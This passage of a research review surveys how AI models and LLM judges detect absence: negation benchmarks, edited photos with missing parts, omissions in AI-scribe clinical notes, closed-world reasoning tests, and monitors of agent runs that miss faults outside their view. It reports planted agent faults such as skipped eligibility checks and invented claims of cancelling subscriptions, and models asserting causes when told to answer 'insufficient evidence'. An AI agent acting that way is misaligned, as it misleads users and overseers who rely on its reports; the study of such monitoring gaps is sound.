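This explanation doesn't fit the clearest example, the Cambrian models, which scored 55.7% on negated questions with 8 billion parameters, 50.3% with 13 billion and 59.9% with 34 billion. The two smaller models scored almost the same on the original questions, 83.8% and 83.6%, so better vision can't explain the dip. Solving the formula for $n$ gives about 58%, 50% and 63%, which means that the middle model took the negation into account less often than the other two. In four of the seven model families (Qwen2-VL, Molmo, DeepSeek-VL and InstructBLIP), scores on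 negated questions rose with size, so the U-shape is at best a tendency in some families.

Smaller models have since scored about as well on NegVQA as the 72-billion-parameter models in the original test, though still well below humans. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, report scores of 70.6% for Qwen3-VL and 73.2% for LLaVA-OneVision2, both with 8 billion parameters.

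Cai and colleagues also raised the score of another model, InternVL3-8B, from 65.1% to 79.1% without any training, by adding a one-sentence strategy for each type of question to the prompt. The model evidently extracted enough from the images to answer many questions it had got wrong. However, one strategy is to choose the option with the incorrect attribute, which matches how Zhang and colleagues constructed the right answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about how the test was built rather than from better handling of negation. A simpler instruction, to drop the "not", answer the question and then pick the other option, cut the score of Qwen3-VL-2B from 51.0% to 29.8%.

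### Negation in text alone

Language models have a long record of trouble with negation even though ordinary prose is full of it, which suggests that rarity is not the whole problem. Cai and colleagues trace the record to 2020, when Kassner and Schütze, and separately Ettinger, found that the language models of the time failed to distinguish questions from their negations. On benchmarks from 2023, large language models still failed to reason under negation.

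The newest results on negation are surprisingly poor. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation and asked again. For example, they asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a good answer. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 37% to 71%. Two of the six question sources involve images, but the models failed at least as often on the text questions.

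These percentages probably overstate how often models misread a "not" in ordinary instructions, because people hardly ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model that took the "not" for a typing error would also answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues' other findings suggest that odd wording doesn't fully explain the failures. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also gave certain answers to negated questions more often than others, and failed more often when one of these was the answer they should have avoided.

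Yoon and colleagues then examined the internal workings of four open models. The negation changed a model's internal state in much the same way across very different questions. In response, later parts of the network weakened the recall of "Madrid" and boosted another city, often a common choice such as Paris. When the researchers removed this shared change from Gemma 3 12B, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases. The model does register the "not", but the resulting shift away from the original answer can be too weak when that answer has strong support.

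This counts against the simplest version of the data view, in which the model never learned what "not" means. Training data could still explain why the push is too weak. Ordinary text contains many statements that Madrid is the capital of Spain and very few questions about which city is not the capital.

### Understanding "not" and establishing absence

A more basic objection to using any of this as evidence about absence reports is that understanding a negated sentence is different from noticing that something is missing. A model that fails on "What is not the capital of Spain?" or "Who did not write this book?" has misread a sentence, since nothing is missing in either case. A monitor that reads every "not" correctly could still overlook a skipped eligibility check.

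To separate the two skills, researchers have to test for absence without relying on negation. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) come close in *MissingBench-Verified*. They made 452 pairs of original and edited photos by removing one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from real photos. They asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

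In October 2026, nine current models gave the right answer for 94% to 100% of the originals but 40% to 70% of the edited photos. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the edited photos with 70.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9%. Three human annotators, who didn't know which photos were edited, were right about 98% of the edited ones. This somewhat overstates human accuracy, because Luo and colleagues re-edited photos that most of the annotators got wrong.

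With the original as the clean twin, the paired flag difference ranges from 0.36 to 0.67 across models, so every model can detect some missing parts. But the answer "visible" is weak evidence that a part is there. When GPT-6.1 Sol gives that answer, the odds that the part is missing fall by only about half.

One of the answer options contains the word "not". To check whether this caused the errors, Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The models listed the removed part for between 20% and 49% of the edited photos, and they ranked in the same order as before. This request contained no negation, so misreading one can't explain these errors.

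A better explanation is that the models report what such an object usually has. This also stems from training data, but not from the shortage of negated captions. Nearly every bicycle in a training set has a handlebar, so a model can learn to infer the handlebar from the rest of the bicycle. Luo and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-VL-8B. A simple classifier using the model's internal state distinguished edited photos from originals far better than the model's own answers did, but it may have detected traces of the editing rather than the missing part. Even when the researchers told the models, after their first answer, that an object detector had failed to find the part, between 44% and 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

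Not every model leans towards "yes". In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models about objects that were present but unusual in a scene and about typical objects that had been removed. When GPT-5.2 said that an object was there, it was right 97.6% of the time, but it recognised only 80.5% of the objects present. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, while Gemini 3 Flash recognised more of the objects but was wrong more often when it said "yes". The test encourages denials, though, because in half of the questions about present objects, the prompt first suggests or asserts that the object is absent.

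In audio, how well models recognise absence depends heavily on the question. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played models noise without any speech and asked "What does the speaker say in the recording?", which presupposes a speaker. GPT-4o-Audio handled 6.0% of these questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1%. Models can do far better when asked whether a sound is present. *SpotSound* (2026) reports that Audio Flamingo 3 correctly judged 95.0% of absent sounds and 85.5% of present ones, although Kimi-Audio reached only 60.5% and 51.8%.

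Kuan and Lee's own method also suggests that detecting absence and understanding negation are separate skills. They asked an audio model about one sound at a time to find out which sounds were absent from their recordings, and a human checker agreed with 445 of its 460 absence reports. The model thus identified absent sounds fairly reliably for a benchmark on which other audio models failed to understand "no human speech". Because the models were different, this doesn't prove that a single model can have one skill without the other. Researchers could test that by asking the same model two questions about the same edited photos, "Is the handlebar there?" and "Is the handlebar missing?" Errors on both questions would indicate trouble detecting absence, and errors on only the second would indicate trouble with the wording.

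## The view that the model first needs a list of what should be there

In the tests on edited photos, the question named the part to look for, such as a bicycle's handlebar. Someone who asks a model to check a clinical note or an agent's log usually can't name what to look for. They ask whether anything is missing, so the model has to work out what should be there before it can notice a gap. On this view, models fail mainly at that first step, because they are far better at judging whether a named item is missing than at coming up with the items to check.

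A missing item gives a reviewer nothing to ask about, and Chen and colleagues prove that even perfect judgment doesn't solve this problem. If a reviewer could consult an oracle that always knows whether a given item belongs on a list, the reviewer would still have to ask about every possible item to rule out an omission. The oracle's answers about the other items would be the same whether or not an unnamed item belonged.

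The proof applies to people as well as models, but reviewers can still notice some omissions. If they know that a list should have ten items, they can see that a list of nine is too short, though not which item is missing. Experiments are needed to measure how often a model thinks of the missing item.

### Judging and listing

Chen and colleagues first compared the two skills on sets with indisputable members. They showed a model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "ends in s" or "has eight or more letters". The model either listed all the words that fit or answered yes or no about one word at a time. A program worked out the right answers. The table gives F1 in per cent over 240 such puzzles for Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024. In the last column, the model turned the rule into a short program, which was then run on the words.

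| Model size (parameters) | Listing the words | Judging one word at a time | Writing the rule as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 25.9 | 59.9 | 99.9 |
| 7 billion | 40.5 | 65.7 | 97.8 |
| 14 billion | 47.5 | 76.1 | 99.9 |
| 72 billion | 48.3 | 76.9 | not tested |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt contained the rule and the models only had to translate it into code. But it shows that the models understood the rule, so their poor lists had another cause.

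That cause can't have been failing to think of candidates, since all 15 words were in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no on every word within a single answer, the largest model scored 71.4%, almost the same as the 71.8% it got, scored the same way, when it judged the words in separate calls. The 7-billion model gained much less, from 40.5% to 47.1%. The view therefore needs amending, because having the candidates in the prompt didn't help the largest model much until the answer format also forced it to give a verdict on each one.

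### Planted errors in an answer key

Chen and colleagues used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to test reviewing. The model saw a definition, an example sentence and a proposed list of all the words with that meaning. They had added two wrong words to some lists and removed two right words from others. The model could propose both removing and adding words.

Qwen2.5-7B caught 70.6% of the wrong inclusions and recovered 10.0% of the omissions. The 72-billion model managed 86.0% and 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 unsupported additions to lists that were already complete, against 1.10 for the smaller model. A reviewer that suggests that many words will hit some of the missing ones by luck. (WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, so a few of the unsupported words were probably right.)

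To rule out ambiguity from synonyms, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on the word puzzles, where it could see all 15 candidates. It named the planted wrong word in 94.3% of cases and the missing word in 63.6%. But it also proposed a removal for 64.0% of the correct lists and an addition for 54.4%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves about 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

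This subtraction is stricter than the paired flag difference because it requires the model to name the exact word on a faulty list and penalizes any needless edit to a correct list. GPT-5.1's result of −0.27 for omissions on the synonym task therefore doesn't mean that it was worse than chance at noticing them.

Chen and colleagues also report figures from a school-assessment service in which models wrote the answer keys. Among 2,586 failed fill-in questions, the service's automatic evaluator attributed 316 to omissions from the key and 33 to wrong inclusions. But the evaluator repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts when it graded the same questions again, so the roughly ten-to-one ratio is a hint at best.

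### Where the list comes from

If models judge better than they list, one could have a model produce many candidates and then judge each. Chen and colleagues tried this on the synonym task. They sampled ten answers, pooled the words and asked the same model about each one. The pools contained at most 55% of the valid words on average, and the model judged its own near-misses poorly. The resulting lists were no better overall than a single attempt. The model had to draw every candidate from memory in this task. It is in a much better position with a clinical note or a customer-support log, where a transcript or written procedure can supply the candidates.

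Test suites are a harder case. A suite defines which programs count as correct, and someone has to derive its tests from a prose description. Qwen2.5 models that judged individual programs with an F1 of 74% to 90% wrote suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is different, because these suites mostly failed by inventing requirements or miscalculating what a program should return. One suite required an error message for malformed input, which the description never mentioned.

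A simple remedy is to discard any test suite that rejects a program already known to be correct. This cut the false-rejection rate from 58–81% to about 5% or less for the Qwen models, but at most 39% of the suites remained. Replacing wrong expected values with the correct program's outputs made many of the other suites usable. For Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the usable share from 21% to 69%. Both remedies require a correct program, which is often what the user is trying to get.

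### What a faulty key costs in training

An omission from an answer key does more damage when the key is used to train another model. In reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for answers that count as correct makes it more likely to give such answers. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to supply one word for a definition. Half of the training runs used WordNet as the answer key, and the other half used a key written by Qwen2.5-14B. The model-written key contained 50.7% of WordNet's words.

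Before training, 56.7% of the model's answers were in WordNet. Training with the model-written key raised this to 72.6%, and training with WordNet raised it to 91.1%. The 18.5-point difference overstates the disadvantage of the model-written key, because WordNet was both one of the training keys and the standard for scoring the answers.

Omissions also caused only part of the loss. After training with the model-written key, about 12% of the model's correct answers would still have gone unrewarded, and 17.9% of the answers the key rewarded were wrong according to WordNet.

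In a cleaner version, the model had to give a whole number that satisfied a rule, such as lying between 20 and 80 and being divisible by 3 or 5. The model-written key was now nearly complete, with a recall of 92.6%. Training with it gave an accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 97.2% for the exact key. The loss of 1.9 points is small, but accuracy was lower with the model-written key in all six pairs of runs. Someone who saw only the rewards would not have noticed the loss, because the rewards were based on the same faulty key.

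### Clinical notes with a known omission

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice omissions. They work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. They tested its deployed judge among others, and they recommend a pipeline of their own.

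Fox and colleagues needed notes with exactly one known gap, so they first needed notes without gaps. Public collections of mock consultations include notes by clinicians, but an AI audit of 98 of these notes found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one, with an average of 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. They therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript, further model calls checked the list, and another call corrected the clinician's note against it. They tested the listing step on scenarios for which human authors had already written fact lists, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts.

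Deleting a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. The researchers found every mention, deleted the relevant passages and had two models from different families check the result. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed, usually because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The final set has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with a commission, and the main tests use 495 of them.

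The eight judge designs combine three two-way choices. The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note is complete. It gives a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. It is run once, or eight times with the results averaged. All eight designs used the same GPT model without reasoning.

Paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for errors of commission and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. On single notes, the design that caught the most omissions flagged 42.3% of the notes that had one and 32.1% of the clean notes. Designs that gave scores flagged fewer notes but were no better at telling the two kinds apart. The best of them flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes.

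The commission pairs were built in an earlier round, which might have made them easier. But when Fox and colleagues kept only the newly built omission pairs, the difference between commissions and omissions grew slightly.

### Why rewording, voting and prompt optimisation did not help

Most of these remedies changed how often the judge flagged notes but did not make it much better at telling which notes had an omission. For instance, asking the eight designs about completeness as well as accuracy raised both detection and false alarms.

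The prompt for the company's deployed judge contained a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting the line changed little. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. This was the most successful rewording, but paired discrimination on omissions was still only 0.56, compared with 0.89 on commissions for the judge as deployed.

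Voting helped even less. Averaging eight answers reduces random variation, but it can't correct for an omission that the judge misses every time.

Fox and colleagues then used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a second model review what went wrong and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that do well. In the main search for a whole-note judge, the winning prompt gained 0.073 in paired discrimination on the 20 consultations that GEPA used to choose it, but 0.004 on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used. Three runs of the original prompt on those 47 had ranged from 0.531 to 0.649, so the second gain was far too small to distinguish from noise.

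But GEPA tested every candidate prompt without reasoning and with a limit on answer length. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, which takes more room than these settings allowed. When Fox and colleagues gave this prompt a reasoning budget, its paired discrimination rose from 0.546 to 0.669. So these searches don't show what prompt optimisation could achieve with a judge that is allowed to reason.

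*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader finding. According to Fox and colleagues, it found that judges assessing whether medical chatbots' answers were complete performed at or slightly above chance, and that better rubrics and prompts mostly moved the judges' threshold.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Asking a series of questions about things that might be present worked better than asking "is anything missing?" The full version of Fox and colleagues' pipeline has five steps.

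1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note. It doesn't see the note, so a gap in the note can't affect the list.
2. Another model call removes duplicates and unsupported facts, which leaves about 38, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note states it fully, partly or not at all.
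4. A model takes a second look at each fact that seems absent and has to support its answer with quotations.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Suppose a patient mentions that clindamycin, an antibiotic, once gave her a rash, and the AI scribe leaves this out of the note. (A missing clindamycin allergy is a real item in the test set, and the best whole-note judge overlooked it. The other details are invented.) The first step lists "allergic to clindamycin" along with 37 other facts about her symptoms, examination and treatment. The second grades the allergy as critical, because another doctor might prescribe the drug. In the third step, the judge finds every fact in the note except the allergy, and the fourth step finds no passage that mentions it. The pipeline flags the note, names the allergy and quotes what the patient said, so a clinician has one thing to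 check.

The last step matters because the common alternative, averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, can hide a single omission. This note states 37 of 38 facts, or 97.4%, which is higher than the 95.3% average for clean notes. A threshold on the score would either miss the omitted allergy or flag most clean notes too. On the 47 unseen consultations, the pipeline's rule caught 20.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. A threshold on the coverage score, using the same verdicts, caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

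Restricting the rule to critical facts keeps false alarms down. If each of 38 checks wrongly returned "absent" 1% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the pipeline would flag 32% of complete notes. When Fox and colleagues let supporting facts trigger a flag, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because many good notes leave out a supporting fact.

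The second form of list-then-check is the prompt from GEPA's earlier search. It has the model make the list, do the checks and give a score from 0 to 10, all in one call. Because nearly all clean notes scored 10, the researchers counted a note as flagged if it scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. The table compares the two forms on the full test set.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
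| Notes with an omission, flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission, flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes, flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag contains | the missing fact, its severity and a quotation | a score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Neither form justifies much confidence in a clean report. By the odds formula in the first section, a clean report from the pipeline multiplies the odds of an omission by 0.77, and one from the single prompt multiplies them by 0.67. For critical omissions, the factors are 0.62 for the pipeline and 0.44 for the single prompt.

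The pipeline is also poor at finding commissions, because an invented statement leaves all the listed facts in place. Its coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on commissions, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt. A company that used the pipeline would need a second judge to catch false statements.

### Facts that the note states twice

Suppose the note's allergy section is empty, but the treatment plan mentions that the patient should avoid clindamycin because she is allergic to it. The judge looks for the allergy, finds it in the plan and marks it as present, so the pipeline raises no flag.

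Fox and colleagues had 57 test notes of this kind, in which they deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate. Across the whole collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one in 55 of the 61 such pairs.

It is debatable whether the judges were wrong. In the simpler version of the pipeline, the judge was following its instructions, which count a fact as captured even if it appears in an unexpected section. A doctor who reads the whole note will find the allergy, but one who only glances at the allergy section won't. To catch such cases, a list would have to specify where each fact belongs as well as what it is. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately but haven't tested this.

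### How much the list itself contributes

Fox and colleagues tested a whole-note judge on the 47 unseen consultations, giving it some of the pipeline's advantages one at a time. The table shows paired discrimination on omissions.

| What the judge received | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| The open question, without reasoning | 0.570 |
| The open question and the list of facts | 0.634 |
| The open question and a reasoning budget | 0.670 |
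| The open question, the list and a reasoning budget | 0.699 |
| A separate question about each fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

The two results for the open question with the list come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Still, giving the model the list closed only about a third of the performance gap with the pipeline. As in the word puzzles, requiring a verdict on each item produced the larger gain.

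The case for the single prompt is weaker. With the same reasoning budget, it scored 0.669 and the plain open question scored 0.670, so the instruction to list the facts and check them added nothing on this measure. Fox and colleagues present the pipeline and the prompt as independent routes to the same solution, but the prompt's success may be due mostly to reasoning. The single prompt was usable on individual notes because it gave clean notes a 10, and they didn't test whether the plain question with reasoning would do the same.

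Reasoning had an even larger effect on listing. Chen and colleagues found that turning it on raised GPT-5.1's F1 on the word puzzles from 67.3% to 97.6%, within a point of its F1 for judging, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 88.1% to 96.4%. This fits the view, because a model with room to reason can go through the words one by one before it answers. It also means that users may not have to supply the list when a simple rule generates it. Reasoning helped less reliably where no such rule exists. It raised Opus's F1 for writing test suites from 65.0% to 86.4%, still 9.6 points below its F1 for judging, and did not improve GPT-5.1's score on the same task.

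The gap also narrowed when Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight designs with a Gemini model as the judge. It again caught commissions much better than omissions, but one of the designs now caught 19% to 21% of omissions on single notes with at most 3.6% false alarms, which no design had managed with the GPT model. When both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline caught only 5.6 points more of the omissions than this plain judge (22.1% against 16.5%). Users can't switch off the Gemini model's reasoning, so either the reasoning or the model itself could explain the improvement.

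The pipeline may also have done well partly because of how Fox and colleagues built the test. They defined an omission as a fact that was left out but appeared on a list a model had extracted from the transcript, and the pipeline starts by extracting the same kind of list. They reply that a simpler recipe with different prompts did equally well. But that recipe also extracts facts from the transcript, so its result only rules out that the pipeline's prompts were tailored to the test.

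One of the study's authors, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed. The physician did not know which verdict came from which system and agreed with the pipeline every time. No outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions matter in practice.

Two other studies had contrary results. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that language models were better at writing test oracles, which specify what a program should do, than at recognising which oracles were correct. Chen and colleagues reply that writing a single check is easier than producing a complete set. That is plausible, but it means that judging is not always easier than writing. Fox and colleagues cite the other result, which concerns LLM judges and comes from a study by Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) of hallucinations and omissions in mental health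 chatbots' replies. A chatbot's reply isn't a summary of a transcript, so an omission from it may be a different kind of failure from a scribe's omission of a fact.

### Real notes and the choice of standard

In the hardest test, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. An AI panel that rejected any doubtful finding confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes.

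Fox and colleagues then ran both forms of list-then-check on 87 of these notes with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the panel had confirmed no error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Thresholds that had kept false alarms low on the constructed notes no longer did, because real notes leave out many small things besides the one that matters. Some apparent false alarms may also be real omissions that the strict panel did not count.

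With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight whole-note designs caught 29.9% with a false alarm rate of 9.8%, but it was not given a new threshold. The pipeline's flags were still informative, because in 34 of the 45 notes with a confirmed omission that it flagged, a flag named the fact the panel had confirmed.

The census also shows that error counts depend heavily on what people think a note should contain. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in the audits by human reviewers. When Fox and colleagues switched the same model from a strict review instruction to a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error. Making a fact list also requires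 such a standard, and a list made from a transcript can include only what somebody said aloud.

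## The view that the records decide what can be ruled out

If a patient never mentions an allergy, a judge that reads only the transcript can't notice that the note leaves it out. On this view, every absence report is limited in the same way by its coverage, which is how much of the relevant information somebody recorded and the reporter examined. A more capable model can get more out of a record, but it can't recover information that nobody recorded.

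Of the five views, only this one has a proof of its central claim, and the proof makes no assumptions about the model. But the proof shows only what an incomplete record rules out. Experiments have to determine whether a complete record is enough.

### When a missing entry means "no"

Min and colleagues state exactly when a missing entry justifies the answer "no". Let $S(q)$ be everything the question asks about and $S(E)$ everything the evidence claims to cover. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, "no" is correct only when

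$$E \text{ is complete for } S(E) \quad \text{and} \quad S(q) \subseteq S(E).$$

Otherwise the correct answer is "unknown". The condition on the right is called scope containment. In another version of the conference example from the first section, the question covers papers in all tracks, but the evidence is the official index of the main track. Although that index is complete, the answer is still "unknown" because a paper in another track might have "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A reader who only looks for words like "official" will get this wrong.

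A model can make two errors here. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence doesn't cover the question, and a monitor prone to it gives false assurance. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the evidence does cover the question, and a monitor prone to it can rule out almost nothing.

The CROWN-QA benchmark has 2,500 pairs of synthetic cases on topics such as student records, grant eligibility and drug contraindications. The two cases in a pair have the same question and listed facts, but their descriptions of the coverage differ, so the correct answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly, so always giving the same answer scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%. The scores in the table are percentages.

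| Model and prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no rule | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule stated | 26.9 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no rule | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule stated | 13.3 | 19.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
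| Gemma-4-12B, no rule | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule stated | 44.6 | 5.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8 | 4.9 | 70.9 |

All three are small models, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best current models perform. Stating the rule and letting the models reason helped all of them. Other prompts mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt cut its over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. Asking the models to review their first answer made Qwen even more cautious but increased Gemma's over-closure.

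The models did worst when the text only implied how complete a source was. Some cases describe the source as a "system of record" or a "master index", while the matching cases describe it as an "activity feed" or a "highlights digest". Under the four main prompts, the models correctly judged 82% to 100% of the complete sources but at most 28% of the partial ones. The researchers set the correct answers when they built the cases, and some readers might dispute whether an "activity feed" has to be partial.

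In another condition, the models had to write down what the question asked and what the evidence covered before they decided. When the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (45% to 72% of errors, depending on the model), where the model had misjudged what kind of source it was reading.

Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of cases from real conference proceedings and drug labels. With the rule and reasoning, the models did well on the proceedings when they saw complete title indexes. They correctly answered "no" in at least 89% of cases when the indexes covered the whole question, and "unknown" in at least 94% when an index covered only part of it. When they saw only a selection of titles, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in 67% of cases, Haiku in 28% and Gemma in 3%. On the drug labels, where numbered headings show where each section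 starts and ends, all three models were right at least 95% of the time about full sections and about single subsections.

### When the text states which records are complete

Larger models make a different mistake when the text states how to treat missing facts. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) pairs each of 320 short scenarios with three different rules: the open-world and closed-world rules from the first section, and a local rule, which treats missing facts as false only for the kinds of fact that the prompt lists as complete. In one scenario, software has passed its tests and also needs approval before release, but the text does not say that it was approved. The claim that it may be released is therefore unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule.

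Overall accuracy for the six models ranged from 71.2% to 99.9%. This overstates how well they did, because a program that applied the same rule every time would score 70%. In the 192 scenarios where the correct answer depends on the rule, the models got all three versions right 18.2% to 99.3% of the time.

The models had the most trouble with the local rule. When the relevant kind of fact was listed as complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "false" in 62% of cases and Mistral Medium 3.5 in 57%. Their wrong answers were usually "unknown". Neither model ever treated an unlisted kind of fact as complete. When the same scenarios called for a decision, both models asked for more information in over a fifth of the cases where they should have refused.

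The models in CROWN-QA tended to assume that the records were complete when they had to infer it, while most of those in ClosureBench tended to doubt it when the prompt declared it. The tests differ in too many ways to show why the results diverged. Llama 4 Maverick, which is older than the DeepSeek and Mistral models, got 99.3% of the 192 scenarios right, so the task is well within reach of current models. Both benchmarks confirm that coverage determines the correct answer. But every prompt contained the information needed to judge the coverage, so the models' errors weren't due to missing information.

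### Faults that leave the judge's view unchanged

Some faults are beyond any model. Take a faulty run $x$ and its clean twin $x_0$, and let $V$ be the part of a run that the judge sees. Suppose the fault leaves this part unchanged, so $V(x) = V(x_0)$. If the judge's verdict depends only on what it sees, apart from chance, then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid V(x)) = P(\text{flag} \mid V(x_0)).$$

The judge is equally likely to flag either run, so the expected paired flag difference is zero over any number of such pairs. Recall on these faults equals the false-alarm rate on their twins, and by the odds formula in the first section, a clean report then doesn't change the odds of such a fault. The judge needs new information to do better, for example from querying the database itself. A larger model, a better prompt or a vote among several judges can't provide it.

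Mohammadi tested this on the simulated customer-support desk, using 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. Four of the six types of fault don't affect the agent's reply to the customer. In these four, the agent looks up the order again instead of the refund policy, requests the policy for an invented product code, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the wrong amount. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

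The judge was catching none of the faults, even though those figures put its recall as high as three quarters. In all 151 pairs for which it had also judged the clean twin, it gave both runs the same verdict with the same confidence and the same explanation. Faults planted in refund cases had high recall because the judge tended to flag refunds even when they were correct, as it did in 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with newer software for running the model, recall on the same four types fell to between 20% and 26%, though the judge's input had not changed.

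The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of these types and none of the 100 clean runs. (With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.)

That judge had both more information and different instructions, so the repeat test varied the two separately. The table shows the paired difference in flags for faults that leave the reply unchanged.

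| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped when the judge could not see the agent's steps, but the instruction still mattered when it could. The judge that saw everything and was told to assess the reply caught every skipped check and every wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy.

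A complete view was also not enough to catch reliably one type of fault that does change the reply. In this type, the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented statement, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when the log contains no subscription. The judge that checked each step caught an invented voucher in 8 of 8 cases, but caught the other three invented statements in only 1 of 42. In the subscription case, it found all six steps correct and cleared the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

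The results come from one simulated environment and one capable judge, and planted faults may not resemble real ones. When Mohammadi had a model handle 60 cases itself, a rule-based checker flagged 13 runs, all because the model had stopped too early, a fault that is visible in the reply. The checker can't detect two of the six types of fault. The proof holds for any judge, but it doesn't establish how many real faults are invisible.

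### Logs that show a failure but not where it began

The same limit applies to more capable models. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated workflows in which an agent has to update a particular record, such as a support ticket. In a faulty run, one component chooses a reference to the wrong ticket. Several steps later, another component follows that reference and updates the ticket, and a final check reports the error. Five models had to determine whether a run had failed and which step caused the failure.

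With complete logs, all five models recognised nearly every failure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also found the step that caused it in 97.2% of cases, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 33.8%. The researchers then reduced the logs to the generic fields that two common logging standards define. The models still recognised almost every failure, but none found the cause in more than 0.5% of cases. A person with those logs would know that something had gone wrong but couldn't rule out any single component as the cause.

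Removing only the references that each component had chosen cut every model's success at finding the cause to zero. The missing information alone doesn't explain a score that low. Without the references, the faulty runs formed pairs with identical logs but different causes, so a model could still have been right on up to half of them. The models scored zero because in 98% of cases they named the later step, where the wrong reference took effect.

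Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models would answer "insufficient evidence" when a log could not settle the cause. They used pairs of identical logs with different causes and instructed the models to give that answer in such cases. Claude Opus 5 still named a single cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. No model named a cause when the researchers removed much more from the logs. Apparently the models could identify an obviously thin log as insufficient but often failed to do so when a detailed log lacked the deciding entry.

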